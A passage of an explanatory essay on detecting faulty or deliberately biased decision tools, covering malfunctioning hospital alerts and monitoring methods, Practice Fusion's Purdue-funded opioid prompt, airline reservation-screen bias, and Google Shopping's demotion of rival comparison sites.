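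The same problem affects the survey in the 2016 paper. Wright and colleagues emailed a mailing list for chief medical information officers, who oversee the clinical software at hospitals and other health organisations, and received 29 replies. Twenty-seven officers had seen at least one malfunction at their organisation, and 19 said malfunctions happened at least once a year. Twenty-four had heard about malfunctions from users, while only six had found any by reviewing data on how their alerts performed. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their procedures would stop every malfunction before it reached users.

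Wright and colleagues describe the sample as unrepresentative. People who had dealt with a malfunction may have been more likely to answer, so 27 out of 29 is a poor estimate of the rate across American hospitals. It is still good evidence that malfunctions were not unique to the Brigham.

A user's report also has to reach someone who can act on it. At the Brigham, users often knew about faults that surprised the software developers and the people in charge of patient safety. *Cranky comments*, by Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, found some of those users' complaints in the reasons doctors typed when they dismissed alerts. A student who happened to be reading the reasons had noticed how angry some of them were. Comments on an alert recommending a beta blocker included "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid".

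The researchers then examined all 120 rules that had received at least ten comments and classified 62 as broken, meaning each had fired at least once when, by its own logic, it shouldn't have. That is a low threshold, but doctors had already noticed these faults and described them in their comments. The comments went into a database for audits, and the people who maintained the rules didn't routinely read them. The hospital group now emails those people every comment from the previous 24 hours.

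### Counting alerts

Hospitals can also look for faults without waiting for complaints by counting how often each alert fires. The usual tool is a control chart, which plots the counts over time and marks the range that chance alone would normally produce. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends the same charts for monitoring medical AI.

Suppose an alert fires 100 times on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10. The limits are commonly set three standard deviations from the average, which here means 70 and 130. If the counts follow a bell curve, a working alert's count will fall outside the limits about once a year. If the alert breaks completely, its count drops to zero and crosses the lower limit on the first day. Anyone watching such a chart in 2009 would have seen the lead alert's collapse just as easily.

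Partial failures are harder to see. If 5% of the alerts disappear, the average falls to 95, and nearly every day's count is still within the limits. On average, the chart would take about five months to flag the change. A running total of the shortfall works better. Each day, the hospital adds the difference between the expected and actual counts, subtracts a small allowance for chance, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative:

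*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + 100 − *x*ₜ − 2.5)

Here *x*ₜ is the day's count and *S*ₜ is the running total. While the alert works, the allowance keeps bringing the total back towards zero. Once 5% of the alerts are missing, the total grows by an average of 2.5 a day and passes an alarm level of 80 in about a month, with no more false alarms than the chart. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* describes a version for prescribing in England's health service, designed to catch small changes that standard control charts miss. The arithmetic would work for anything countable, including features of an AI assistant's answers.

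A cumulative sum still needs a reliable figure for the expected count. If the hospital keeps updating that figure from recent months, a slow decline in how often an alert fires also lowers the expected count, making the decline harder to detect. The amiodarone alert also began firing less often a year after the change that caused the decline, so an engineer who noticed the decline might have looked for a recent cause and found none.

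Monitoring the data that a rule uses can be quicker. At one site in the taxonomy, an analyst noticed a sudden dip in prescriptions for one brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine. Doctors had switched to a new brand, which the hospital had added to its drug list but not to the rule for monitoring patients on carbamazepine. At the Brigham, a similar check would have shown that new amiodarone prescriptions under number 40 stopped in November 2009, about a year before any patient could have missed an alert.

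### Alerts that were never right

A chart of past counts is little help if an alert has been wrong since its launch, as in 37 of the 68 cases in the taxonomy, because a steady stream of wrong alerts looks the same as a steady stream of right ones. Aaron and colleagues point out that doctors' comments can expose some of these faults, but nobody comments on an alert that has never appeared.

Test patients can expose both kinds of fault. A test patient is an invented record for which the hospital already knows whether the alert should fire, so the test doesn't depend on the alert's history. Wright's demonstration was an accidental test of this sort. A program that opened a few such records every night would check the alerts on behalf of all the doctors who use the system, but it would find only the faults that those records triggered.

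### The cost of following up

Someone still has to explain why an alert count looks odd. In the Oregon study, one expert looked at five years of charts for 226 alerts and picked out 21 that seemed abnormal. Investigation confirmed four as malfunctions and cleared eight. The other nine remained unexplained, partly because each edit to a rule overwrote the previous version. Neither users nor analysts had previously noticed any of the four confirmed faults. One involved a flu vaccination alert that someone had to switch on by hand every season. It was missing in two winters because the analyst who normally switched it on was on leave.

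Kassakian and colleagues also tried automatic control charts, which they could apply to 154 of the alerts. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 alerts in that group that the expert had found suspicious, plus 44 that the expert had considered normal. The comparison relied on the expert's judgment, so some of the 44 may have had real faults. Even so, a hospital that investigated every flag would spend much of its time on alerts that were working.

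The Mayo Clinic had far more alerts to monitor. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined its hospital alerts from January to June 2023. The software generated 51,132,636 alert events, and 92.7% of them interrupted no one. The remaining 3.7 million came from about 1,500 different alerts. Eleven of these alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, in which a user dismisses an alert without acting on it. Eight of the 11 had been steady, while three had risen sharply.

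One of those three warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. It surged in April 2023 and came to account for almost 10% of overrides. A panel of more than thirty experts was unfamiliar with the alert. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the software, but the hospital had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19 at around that time. The alert was also interrupting bedside nurses, who felt that monitoring infection control was not their job. The researchers recommended limiting it to infection-control administrators.

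The Mayo team wanted to reduce needless interruptions, so it looked only at alerts that users had seen and overridden. An alert that stops firing produces no overrides, so when the Brigham's lead alert broke, it would have seemed to improve by that measure.

Reading patients' records avoids this blind spot, because a reviewer can find patients who should have triggered an alert and check whether it appeared. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes eight malfunctions in a single alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure at Mass General Brigham, the group that includes Brigham and Women's. The researchers traced the causes mainly through clinicians' feedback and reviews of patients' records.

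## A prescribing prompt paid for by an opioid maker: Practice Fusion, 2016 to 2019

Practice Fusion, a software company in San Francisco, added a misleading alert on purpose, whereas the faulty alerts at the Brigham were accidents that nobody profited from. The company gave doctors its patient-record system for free and earned money from drug companies, some of which paid it to build clinical decision support alerts. Such deals were legal if the alerts followed medical guidelines. Merck, for example, paid for vaccine reminders, according to Brouwer (2020), a Vermont reporter. Purdue Pharma, which makes the opioid painkiller OxyContin, paid Practice Fusion $959,700 for a prompt about pain, and both companies expected the prompt to increase Purdue's opioid sales.

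Practice Fusion admitted this in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), part of an agreement that let it avoid a trial. The document calls Purdue "Pharma Co. X" because prosecutors had not yet charged it. Purdue pleaded guilty to its part in the scheme later that year. The charges against Practice Fusion, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), include details that the company did not formally admit.

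### From a safety check to a sales tool

Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in autumn 2013. They considered helping doctors check whether a patient was suitable for long-term opioid treatment, including whether the patient had a history of substance abuse, but dropped the idea. By March 2015, Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses of its leading opioid, and Practice Fusion offered its software to change that. Practice Fusion's staff estimated that a pain prompt would bring Purdue 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. They left the estimate out of the written proposal and planned to discuss it with Purdue in person.

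In the contract, which took effect on 1 March 2016, the companies promised to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of Purdue's products. Yet according to a summary of their first design call, success meant more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs. Purdue's director of online marketing reviewed drafts and asked for a box that doctors could tick when they started a patient on an extended-release opioid. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience prescribing these drugs, approved adding them as a treatment option.

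### Three alerts and a menu

The prompt went live on about 6 July 2016 and consisted of three alerts. The first encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten. The second suggested a questionnaire called the Brief Pain Inventory if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. The third called for a follow-up plan if the patient had scored four or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

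To write the plan, the doctor chose from a drop-down menu of ten entries in alphabetical order. Opioids came seventh, after options such as physical therapy and non-opioid painkillers. Short-acting and extended-release opioids shared one entry.

Extended-release opioids deliver the drug over many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose than short-acting ones. In March 2016, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. People at both companies who were designing the prompt read the guideline but did not apply its recommendations.

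| CDC guideline | The prompt |
|---|---|
| Prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain | Opioids appeared on an equal footing with other treatments |
| Start with short-acting opioids | Both kinds appeared in the same entry |
| Keep extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain | Two scores of four out of ten were enough to bring up the menu |
| Consider them only after at least a week of daily short-acting opioids | The menu was the same for patients who had never taken an opioid |

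Someone who sprained an ankle in May and strained their back in July could therefore qualify, even if neither pain lasted more than a few days. The list of treatments came partly from a medical journal article that carried a warning against using it as instruction for treating chronic pain. Purdue's staff asked for the article's treatments "plus opioids", and they and Practice Fusion left out the article's advice on preventing misuse, such as screening patients for addiction.

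Each screen still looked like ordinary medicine. Doctors are supposed to ask about pain, and a federal quality measure called for a follow-up plan when a patient had it. Opioids belong on a full list of pain treatments, and alphabetical order doesn't seem to favour any treatment. The doctor could always choose something else.

The menu also contained no brand names, but Purdue didn't need it to mention OxyContin. The company had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it would benefit from nearly any growth in that market.

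In the charges, the U.S. Department of Justice quotes a list of concerns that a Purdue physician wrote in April 2016, including "Can't look as if we are directing information or therapy". A doctor who knew the CDC guideline well could have objected to the menu, but only as clumsy design, because nothing on the screen showed that marketing staff had helped to write it.

### What the prescribing data showed

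On 14 December 2016, Practice Fusion's staff presented the prompt's first results at Purdue's headquarters. By the end of November, the prompt had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients to 97,000 healthcare providers. The staff reported "a general shift toward EROs from IROs" since the prompt's launch, meaning toward extended-release opioids from immediate-release (short-acting) ones. The shift was largest in emergency medicine, orthopaedics and pain medicine. By spring 2019 the prompt had appeared about 230 million times. Practice Fusion later admitted that providers who received the prompt prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't.

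The higher rate does not measure how many prescriptions the prompt caused. The alerts appeared for patients in pain, so doctors with many such patients saw more alerts and would have prescribed more opioids anyway. Suppose a pain clinic gives extended-release opioids to 10% of its patients and a skin clinic gives them to 0.1%. If only the pain clinic receives the alerts, its doctors prescribe at 100 times the skin clinic's rate even if they all ignore the prompt.

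The shift over time is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on comparing different kinds of doctor. But the company's charts showed the shares of the two types of opioid, and the extended-release share can rise just because doctors write fewer short-acting prescriptions.

Prosecutors concluded that the alerts led to tens of thousands of additional prescriptions for extended-release opioids. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), Practice Fusion would have to admit this only if prosecutors found that it had broken the agreement. The claim is plausible, but the court documents don't include the analysis behind it. An internal Purdue document from October 2016 mentions a test group and a control group of providers. If the companies had assigned providers to these groups at random, comparing the two groups' prescriptions would have given a much better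 estimate of the alerts' effect.

On a symposium poster, the two companies gave the public a more reassuring figure, reporting that the share of care plans listing opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. However, the prompt also led doctors to write thousands more care plans each month, so the number listing opioids could have risen even as the share fell. For example, if 33 of 100 plans list opioids at first and 40 of 200 do later, the share drops from 33% to 20%, but seven more patients have opioids in their plans. The poster also left out what doctors actually prescribed.

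Outsiders could learn that Purdue was working with Practice Fusion, but not that it was paying to increase its own sales. The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* describes a 2017 research report in which Purdue and Practice Fusion staff announced they were studying a tool just like this one.

### Why a single doctor could not see the bias

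If the prosecutors' estimate is right, the effect on a typical doctor was tiny. "Tens of thousands" of extra prescriptions means fewer than 100,000, or less than one for every 2,300 alerts. That averages at most about one extra prescription in nearly three years for each of the 97,000 providers the prompt had reached by November 2016. The effect was probably concentrated in a few specialties, but even there a doctor would have had trouble distinguishing it from chance.

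Let *p* be the share of pain visits that would normally end in an extended-release prescription, *δ* the increase in that share caused by the prompt, and *n* the number of visits. The prompt adds about *nδ* prescriptions. When *p* is small, the number of prescriptions also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(*np*). The ratio of the bias to the chance variation is therefore

*nδ* / √(*np*) = *δ* × √(*n* / *p*)

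Suppose *p* is 1% and the prompt raises it to 1.1%. A doctor with 500 pain visits a year would write 5.5 prescriptions instead of 5, on average, while chance alone moves the number up or down by about 2. The ratio of the increase to the chance variation is 0.2, so the doctor could not notice the change. In the pooled records of 1,000 such doctors, the total would rise from 5,000 prescriptions to 5,500, while chance moves it by only about 70. The ratio is then 7, which is far too large to be explained by chance.

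A total of 5,500 doesn't look suspicious by itself, so someone looking at the pooled records would still need something to compare it with, such as prescribing before the launch or by similar doctors who did not receive the prompt. Practice Fusion had the records and knew the launch date, but it used them to show Purdue how well the prompt was working. Federal health programmes paid for many of the prescriptions, so they also had some of the data, but to find the bias they would have had to know which doctors used the software and when the prompt began.

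Counting alerts, as hospitals do to catch accidental faults, would not have helped. The prompt fired exactly when its designers intended.

### Who knew, and when

Several people at Practice Fusion had reason to worry before the launch. In April 2014, a sales representative received an internal email warning that using a sponsor's money to influence clinical decisions "has legal implications". After a presentation to Purdue in September 2015, one employee forwarded the sales material to another, noting that the proposal had become commercially focused and asking the recipient not to share it. In May 2016, another employee reported that Purdue kept naming "Rx lift", meaning more prescriptions, as the main aim.

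A lawyer from Purdue attended the December 2016 presentation. She pointed out that the prompt had not had a proper legal review at Purdue and considered pausing it. Purdue then asked for documents to review, and the Practice Fusion salesman who had closed the deal collected them. The documents contained no explanation of the prompt's commercial purpose, and the prompt ran for more than two more years.

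The U.S. Department of Justice does not record any of these people telling the doctors who used the software. The worries it quotes were mostly about legal risk, and employees shared them with colleagues. Practice Fusion did not volunteer the information to the government either, even after prosecutors asked for documents about Purdue. The company told them several times that it had found nothing troubling. Steven Mack, who had managed the Purdue account, later admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files from his work laptop, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*.

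### How prosecutors found the deal

The Practice Fusion investigation grew out of a death unrelated to the company or to Purdue. Annette Monachelli, a Vermont innkeeper, died of a brain haemorrhage in 2013, and her husband sued her doctor. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days reports that her electronic record contained an order for a brain scan that was never done. Owen Foster, the government lawyer defending the clinic, suspected its record software, made by eClinicalWorks. The resulting investigation of eClinicalWorks ended in a $155 million settlement in May 2017, and Foster's office used what it had learned to look into other vendors.

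Practice Fusion received its first request for documents in March 2017, as part of a civil investigation. It received five more between April 2018 and January 2019, and a grand jury subpoena in March 2019. The requests concerned the software's federal certification and the company's compliance with laws on kickbacks and patient privacy, according to Miliard in *Allscripts subsidiary Practice Fusion served with grand jury subpoena*.

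The public record does not show what first led prosecutors to the pain prompt. In The Commons' *You have to be as vigilant as ever*, Christina Nolan, then the US attorney for Vermont, credits Foster with discovering the deal in an investigation that began in August 2018, but she would not discuss how the work was done. No whistleblower or doctor's complaint appears in the criminal filings. Foster may have found the deal among documents his office had the legal power to demand.

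| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Onset | About 6 July 2016 |
| First visible sign | By 14 December 2016, in data shown to Purdue |
| Recognition by someone outside the scheme | Probably between August 2018 and spring 2019 |
| Repair | About April 2019 |
| Disclosure | 27 January 2020 |

These dates give a detection lag of 25 to 33 months and a disclosure lag of 9 to 17 months. Recognition came earlier if Purdue's lawyer counts as an outsider, but her recorded objection was to the missing legal review, which doesn't show that she understood what the prompt was for.

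Practice Fusion removed the prompt only after prosecutors said they were ready to bring charges. Its parent company, Allscripts, told investors about the investigation that spring, but doctors learned about the prompt from the news the following January. Jamie Weisman, a dermatologist near Atlanta who had used the software for five years, told the Los Angeles Times that she didn't remember seeing such an alert. She may never have received it, or it may have looked too ordinary to remember.

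Practice Fusion paid $145 million to settle the criminal case and related civil claims. The civil claims included thirteen other deals for sponsored alerts, for which the company did not admit wrongdoing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The company also had to hire an outside organisation to approve any new sponsored alert before doctors saw it. The organisation later resigned, and prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had denied it adequate access to information and witnesses and had failed to replace it, according to the department's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022). The company denied breaking the agreement but paid a $200,000 fine and accepted an extra eleven weeks under its terms.

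## Biased search rankings: airline booking screens and Google

Practice Fusion's menu showed no brand names, so no rival drug company had an obvious reason to investigate it. A biased ranking gives competitors a reason, because moving one company's product up the list moves theirs down and they lose customers. This happened to airlines in the early 1980s, when their competitors owned the screens that travel agents used to find flights, and to price-comparison websites from 2008, when Google began giving its own shopping service a better position than theirs. The airlines that owned the screens were plainly manipulating them, but Google has always maintained that its changes made search better.

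### The airlines that owned the list

Until the mid-1970s, an American travel agent looked up flights in the Official Airline Guide, a printed timetable that covered nearly all airlines. The agent found the fare in separate volumes and telephoned the airline to ask about seats. In 1976, United Airlines announced that it would supply agents with a computer terminal that did all of this, and American Airlines and TWA soon followed. United's system was called Apollo and American's was Sabre. Both listed other airlines' flights too, since agents would have had little use for a terminal that showed only one airline.

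In November 1977, each of the three systems was in about 270 travel agencies. By June 1983, about 14,000 agencies had a terminal, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1984) from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines. Agents sold more than 60% of airline tickets, and agencies with terminals brought in about 90% of the revenue from those sales. Agencies using Sabre accounted for 43% of agents' domestic sales and those using Apollo for 27%. These shares were much higher in some cities, reaching 88% for Sabre in Dallas–Fort Worth and 72% for Apollo in Denver.

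The airlines that owned the booking systems favoured their own flights in the displays, while telling agents that the displays were objective and listed the best flights first. Agents and travellers therefore got worse service from the terminals than they believed.

### How the ranking worked

One method was a small adjustment to an ordinary sorting rule. The Seventh Circuit's *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B* (1985), a federal appeals court ruling on United's challenge to the rules that later banned the practice, gives a hypothetical example. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York at around noon. Frontier Airlines has a nonstop flight at 12:00, and United has an identical one at 12:25. Before sorting the flights, Apollo adds a penalty of 30 minutes to any competitor's flight:

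score = minutes from the requested time + penalty

Frontier's flight scores 0 + 30 = 30, and United's scores 25 + 0 = 25. The lowest score goes first, so United's flight appears at the top.

The screen still showed the correct departure times, so an alert agent could see that Frontier's flight was closer to noon. But the screen had room for only eight flights, so on a busy route a penalty could push a good flight onto the second screen, which the agent saw only after pressing another key. The encyclopedia entry *Airline Reservations* gives the share of flights booked from the first screen as 90%. That figure is second-hand, and many of those flights would have been good choices anyway. However, the Board found support in American's and TWA's internal documents for the view that a flight's chance of being sold fell with each line and each screen it moved down.

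Connecting flights gave the owners more freedom to favour their own flights. A traveller crossing the United States can connect in any of dozens of cities, so each system first chose a short list of connecting cities and then looked for flights through them. If the list left out a competitor's hub, the competitor's flights might not appear on any screen. Delta marketed its system as unbiased, but American alleged that the system's choice of connecting cities favoured Delta's flights.

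A ranking rule can favour the booking system's owner without mentioning any airline. The Board worried, for example, about a rule that showed connections only through the ten largest airports, which would hide an airline that had built its hub at a smaller one. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes a group at American that did what employees called "screen science", looking for criteria that matched the distinctive features of American's own flights.

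United also commissioned studies of how much bias agents would put up with. The studies found that agents were very tolerant of bias and did not work to defeat it, and recommended more bias in a subtler form. In August 1981, United launched a project called Parametric Merchandising, which would vary the bias by route and competitor and keep changing it.

Bias in the scoring rule would be harder to detect if it varied by route and over time. An agent who discovers that every competitor carries a 30-minute penalty can allow for it in each search. If the penalty is 10 minutes on one route and 45 on another, and both change next month, the agent can't use what they learn on one route to correct for the bias on another. American also increased its bias several times, in ways that minimised the chance that agents would notice. After TWA first introduced bias on direct flights, it increased that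 bias twelvefold.

The two largest owners, American and United, aimed much of this bias at each other. American's Sabre system was biased against United more than any other airline, and United's Apollo system was biased the same way against American. Each airline looked for better ways to bias its own screens to make up for the passengers it was losing on the other's.

### What the bias was worth

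American variously estimated that Sabre brought it $78.5 million to $150 million in extra ticket sales in 1980. United estimated its 1983 gain from Apollo at more than $160 million. In internal analyses, airlines often assumed that 80% of such revenue was pre-tax profit, because a plane costs almost as much to fly with an empty seat as with a full one.

These figures reflect more than bias. Agents also preferred the airline that supplied their terminal because they dealt with its staff and liked them, which the industry called the "halo effect". The terminal also had more reliable information about that airline's seats than about other airlines', so a booking with it was less likely to go wrong. The Board thought that bias probably cost travellers tens of millions of dollars a year through higher fares and inconvenience, but it had no exact figure.

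### Who complained

Passengers could hardly have noticed the bias, because they didn't see the booking screen and neither the airlines nor the agents told them about it. A suspicious passenger who tried a second agency would probably have got advice biased toward another airline.

Agents were better placed, because they could open the printed guide or consult a second terminal. But checking took the agent's time, while most of the benefit went to the customer. The owners' contracts also discouraged using a second system. United required agencies to use Apollo for at least 95% of bookings that included a United flight, which effectively stopped them from booking on another system. Agencies with more than one system at the same location accounted for only 12.6% of sales by agencies with terminals.

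A competing airline could spot the bias without help, because it knew its own timetable. If its noon flight appeared below a 12:25 flight in a search for noon departures, it could see from one look at a terminal that something was wrong. It also had a strong motive to look, because on many routes a few passengers per flight made the difference between profit and loss.

By 1982, so many travel agents and airlines had complained to Congress that it asked the Board to investigate. The Association of Retail Travel Agents petitioned for a ban on avoidable bias in March 1983. Eleven airlines, including Pan American and Midway, filed a joint petition in August, and Continental filed its own three days later. The first of these petitions came from users rather than competitors, but these users were professionals who searched for flights all day, and many could remember working without the terminals.

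The dates when the bias began and when people recognised it are uncertain. Owners were already displaying partner airlines, known as co-hosts, more favourably when the systems were small, and United's 1981 project was meant to increase this existing bias. If the bias began with the first terminals in 1976, it took at most about six years to detect, since complaints had reached Congress by 1982.

### How investigators proved it

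A competitor's complaint is easy to dismiss because an airline that is losing passengers has a reason to blame someone else. The Board therefore needed evidence from the systems' owners, and in August 1983 it ordered them to hand over information about their systems. United and American asked the Board to cancel the order, but it refused. The Justice Department, which was running its own investigation, submitted company documents and transcripts of testimony.

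This material included the studies of agents' tolerance, the plans for Parametric Merchandising and the estimates of extra revenue. United argued that the Board should hold a hearing with witnesses but, according to the Federal Register notice, did not dispute that systems listed flights partly based on which airline operated them. American's president, Robert Crandall, went further in testimony to Congress, calling preferential display "the competitive raison d'etre" for creating Sabre. Sandvig and colleagues quote this testimony from a book on the industry.

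The investigators could therefore show intent as well as effect. Test searches would have shown that United's flights came first, but United could have replied that its flights were better. United would have had much more trouble explaining its own research on how to make the bias less noticeable.

Competitors also reported that systems sometimes left out their new fares, showed their full flights as available and showed flights with empty seats as full. The systems' owners blamed human error, while some competitors suspected manipulation. The Board didn't have to settle the question to propose that owners load everyone's information with the same care and speed as their own.

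### What the rules changed

The Board's rules took effect in November 1984, more than three years after United began its project. They required owners to keep displays unbiased, treat airlines equally in booking fees, and share the marketing data their systems generated, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. Owners also had to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to rank flights and how much weight they gave each. The appeals court upheld the rules in 1985.

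Competitors continued to allege that the screens were biased, and the Justice Department identified two ways they could be. A system could limit the connecting flights it listed, or it could give too much preference to connections that stayed with one airline. An airline that owned a booking system and had a large network would gain from the second, even if the same ranking rule applied to every airline.

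GAO suggested that the Department of Transportation, which had taken over from the Board, compare agents who used different systems to find out whether the airlines that owned booking systems still had an advantage. If agents in the same city with similar customers favoured United when they used Apollo and American when they used Sabre, the difference would have to come from the systems or the relationships that came with them.

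By 1988, the Department of Transportation had found that airlines that owned booking systems still earned substantial extra revenue. GAO told Congress that the Department attributed this to the halo effect, travel agents' tendency to favor the airline that owned their system. That may be right, but the revenue could also have come from bias that continued after the ban and was too subtle for anyone to have caught. Sales figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations. An investigator would also need to know the order in which flights appeared and whether agents still preferred the owner when the order was neutral.

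The US government ended most of its rules for reservation systems in 2004 (Federal Register, 2004). US airlines had sold the systems by then. Current regulations (eCFR, the government's online edition) allow a system to favour particular airlines if it displays a clear notice at the top of each set of results. The notice helps only users who read it and then compare the flights elsewhere.

### Foundem and Google Shopping

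In June 2006, Adam and Shivaun Raff launched Foundem, a British site that compared prices for the same product from many shops. Almost immediately, its pages plunged in Google's results, while other search engines continued to rank them normally. This comparison helped the Raffs, because a site that deserved to fall would probably have fallen elsewhere too. They first thought a spam filter had made a mistake and tried to get Google to correct it. They later concluded that Google was holding back a competitor, and complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law.

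| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2006 | Foundem's pages fall in Google's results |
| January 2008 | Google begins favouring its own comparison service in Britain and Germany, according to the Commission |
| November 2009 | Foundem complains to the Commission |
| November 2010 | The Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 27 June 2017 | The Commission finds that Google broke the law and fines it €2.42 billion |
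| November 2021 | The EU's General Court upholds the fine |
| 10 September 2024 | The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismisses Google's appeal |
| November 2025 | A Berlin court orders Google to pay about €465 million to the comparison site Idealo and about €107 million to a competitor, Producto |

Part of the delay before 2017 came from negotiation. After the investigation opened, Google offered three times to change its practices, according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling.

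The European Commission's case was that Google displayed its own comparison service prominently and exempted it from the algorithms that ranked ordinary results, including competing services. At least two of those algorithms tended to push competitors down. Google first applied one in 2004 and the other in 2011, according to EUbusiness, a news service on EU affairs. Even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, only on page four, the Commission reported. Clicks to some competitors' sites fell by more than 90% after Google demoted them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Google fined a record €2.4bn by European Commission*.

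The Commission fined Google for demoting competing comparison sites while exempting its own service from the same treatment. It did not object to demotion in itself, since a search engine has to rank some results low and many comparison sites consisted largely of material copied from shops. Foundem's fall in 2006 was therefore an early sign of trouble, but it came before the conduct that led to the fine. Counting from January 2008, the detection lag was at most 22 months, because Foundem had recognised the problem by the time it complained. The public waited until June 2017, more than seven years after the complaint, for an official finding.

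### How rank changes clicks

The Commission also had to show that position mattered. On desktop computers, the ten ordinary results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on ordinary results, and the top one received about 35%. The first result on page two received about 1%, as EUbusiness reported.

These numbers alone prove little about bias, because a good search engine puts the best results at the top and people should be clicking on them. The cause could be the position or the quality of the result. A simple model separates the two:

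clicks = *e*ₖ × *a*

Here *e*ₖ is the share of searchers who look at position *k*, and *a* is the share of them who find the result worth clicking. In ordinary data, both are usually highest at the top. If an experimenter moves one result to another position, *a* stays the same, so any change in clicks must come from *e*ₖ.

The Commission had evidence from experiments of this kind. Moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half, according to a European Commission fact sheet, so *e*₃ in the model is about half of *e*₁. People may also trust a result more because it comes first. In that case *a* changes too, but position is still the cause. The Commission's evidence also included search results from about 1.7 billion queries, according to the marketing magazine CMO.

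A result on page four ranks thirty-first or lower. All the results beyond page one together got about 5% of clicks, so a comparison site on page four had almost no chance of being chosen, whatever its quality. An engineer who used clicks to judge the demotion might take the site's low count as evidence that people didn't want it, and conclude that demoting it had been a good idea.

Searchers had no reason to suspect any of this. Someone looking for a washing machine saw pictures, prices and shop names, all of which could be accurate. They would have had to turn to page four or already know of a competing site to discover what was missing.

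### Google's defence

Google argued that its changes improved results. Kent Walker, then its general counsel, wrote in 2017 that people usually prefer links that take them straight to a product over links to another site where they have to search again. This is plausible, since many people who search for a washing machine would rather see washing machines than another search box.

But to support that argument, Google would have to show that people still preferred its service when competing services appeared equally prominently. If Google's service is at the top and its competitors are on page four, the difference in their clicks mostly reflects their positions.

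The General Court accepted that Google's ranking algorithms and product displays could be improvements in themselves, but held that this did not justify treating Google's own service differently from competing services. It also held that Google had not shown efficiency gains that outweighed the harm to competition. The Court of Justice agreed in 2024 that the conduct was discriminatory and fell outside fair competition. Google said it would appeal against the Berlin damages rulings.

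The courts were deciding a competition case, so they did not have to measure how much the practice harmed the average searcher. A shopper who paid €10 too much because a cheaper offer was on page four was clearly harmed, but another may have found the right product sooner. So the case is better evidence of who notices a biased ranking than of how much it harms users.

People who don't run a website that could lose traffic can sometimes find favouritism by running searches. Benjamin Edelman, a researcher who studied online markets, reported in 2010 that Google Health came first in his searches for health-related keywords. The results suggested that Google used fixed rules to promote its own services, which it had publicly denied. Google changed its ranking after Edelman's findings received publicity. Sandvig and colleagues point out that someone looking up a symptom might be just as satisfied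 with Google Health as with the Mayo Clinic, and so would have no reason to complain.

### Search spam

A ranking can also get worse when outsiders manipulate it, and the losses may then be spread over thousands of sites. Publishers study what a search engine ranks highly and produce pages to match. Many of these pages are useful, but others exist mainly to make money from visitors, and they count as spam when they offer readers little.

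YouTube had a similar problem in 2012. People could label a video as a response to another, which made YouTube more likely to recommend it to viewers of the original. Some women posted videos with revealing thumbnails as responses to popular news clips and earned advertising money from the extra views. Viewers complained about these "reply girls", but one odd recommendation could have had many causes. Sandvig and colleagues argue that someone would have to study recommendations systematically to learn whether the odd ones formed a pattern.

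In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the results of 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. They looked particularly at affiliate links, which pay a page's owner a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something. A site that earns its money this way has a reason to recommend products it has never tested.

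Only a small share of the product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the reviews in the search results did. The researchers could compare the two because they also ran the searches through a simple search system on a large, fixed collection of web pages, which served as a reference for what the web contained before a commercial search engine ranked it. Pages with more affiliate marketing also tended to have simpler text, and large spam campaigns got into the results of all three search engines.

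Some of the search engines' updates reduced spam, though usually not for long. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the beginning, so the study doesn't support a simple "yes" to the question in its title.

It also couldn't show whether Google had declined over a longer period, because the researchers had no comparable results from, say, 2015. Product reviews attract far more affiliate marketing than most subjects, so the findings may not apply to searches for train times or poems. Affiliate links and simple text are only rough signs of poor quality, because a careful reviewer can earn commissions and clear writing is often simple. To measure the harm directly, the researchers would have needed to know whether people bought worse products.

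No company had Foundem's reason to collect this evidence. An honest reviewer might lose a few readers to each of a hundred spam sites and be unable to tell which sites mattered, or whether readers had just lost interest. Sellers have since begun to plant recommendations in AI assistants too, and those who lose out as a result may have even less evidence of why.

### When competitors stay silent

Competitors can help expose a biased ranking only if they are willing to speak. Airlines depended on Sabre and Apollo for bookings, and the systems' owners could punish a troublesome airline by charging it more or moving its flights further down the screen. The fee for each flight booked ranged from 30 cents to $3.30, and United, which owned Apollo, based its prices on how much an airline competed with it.

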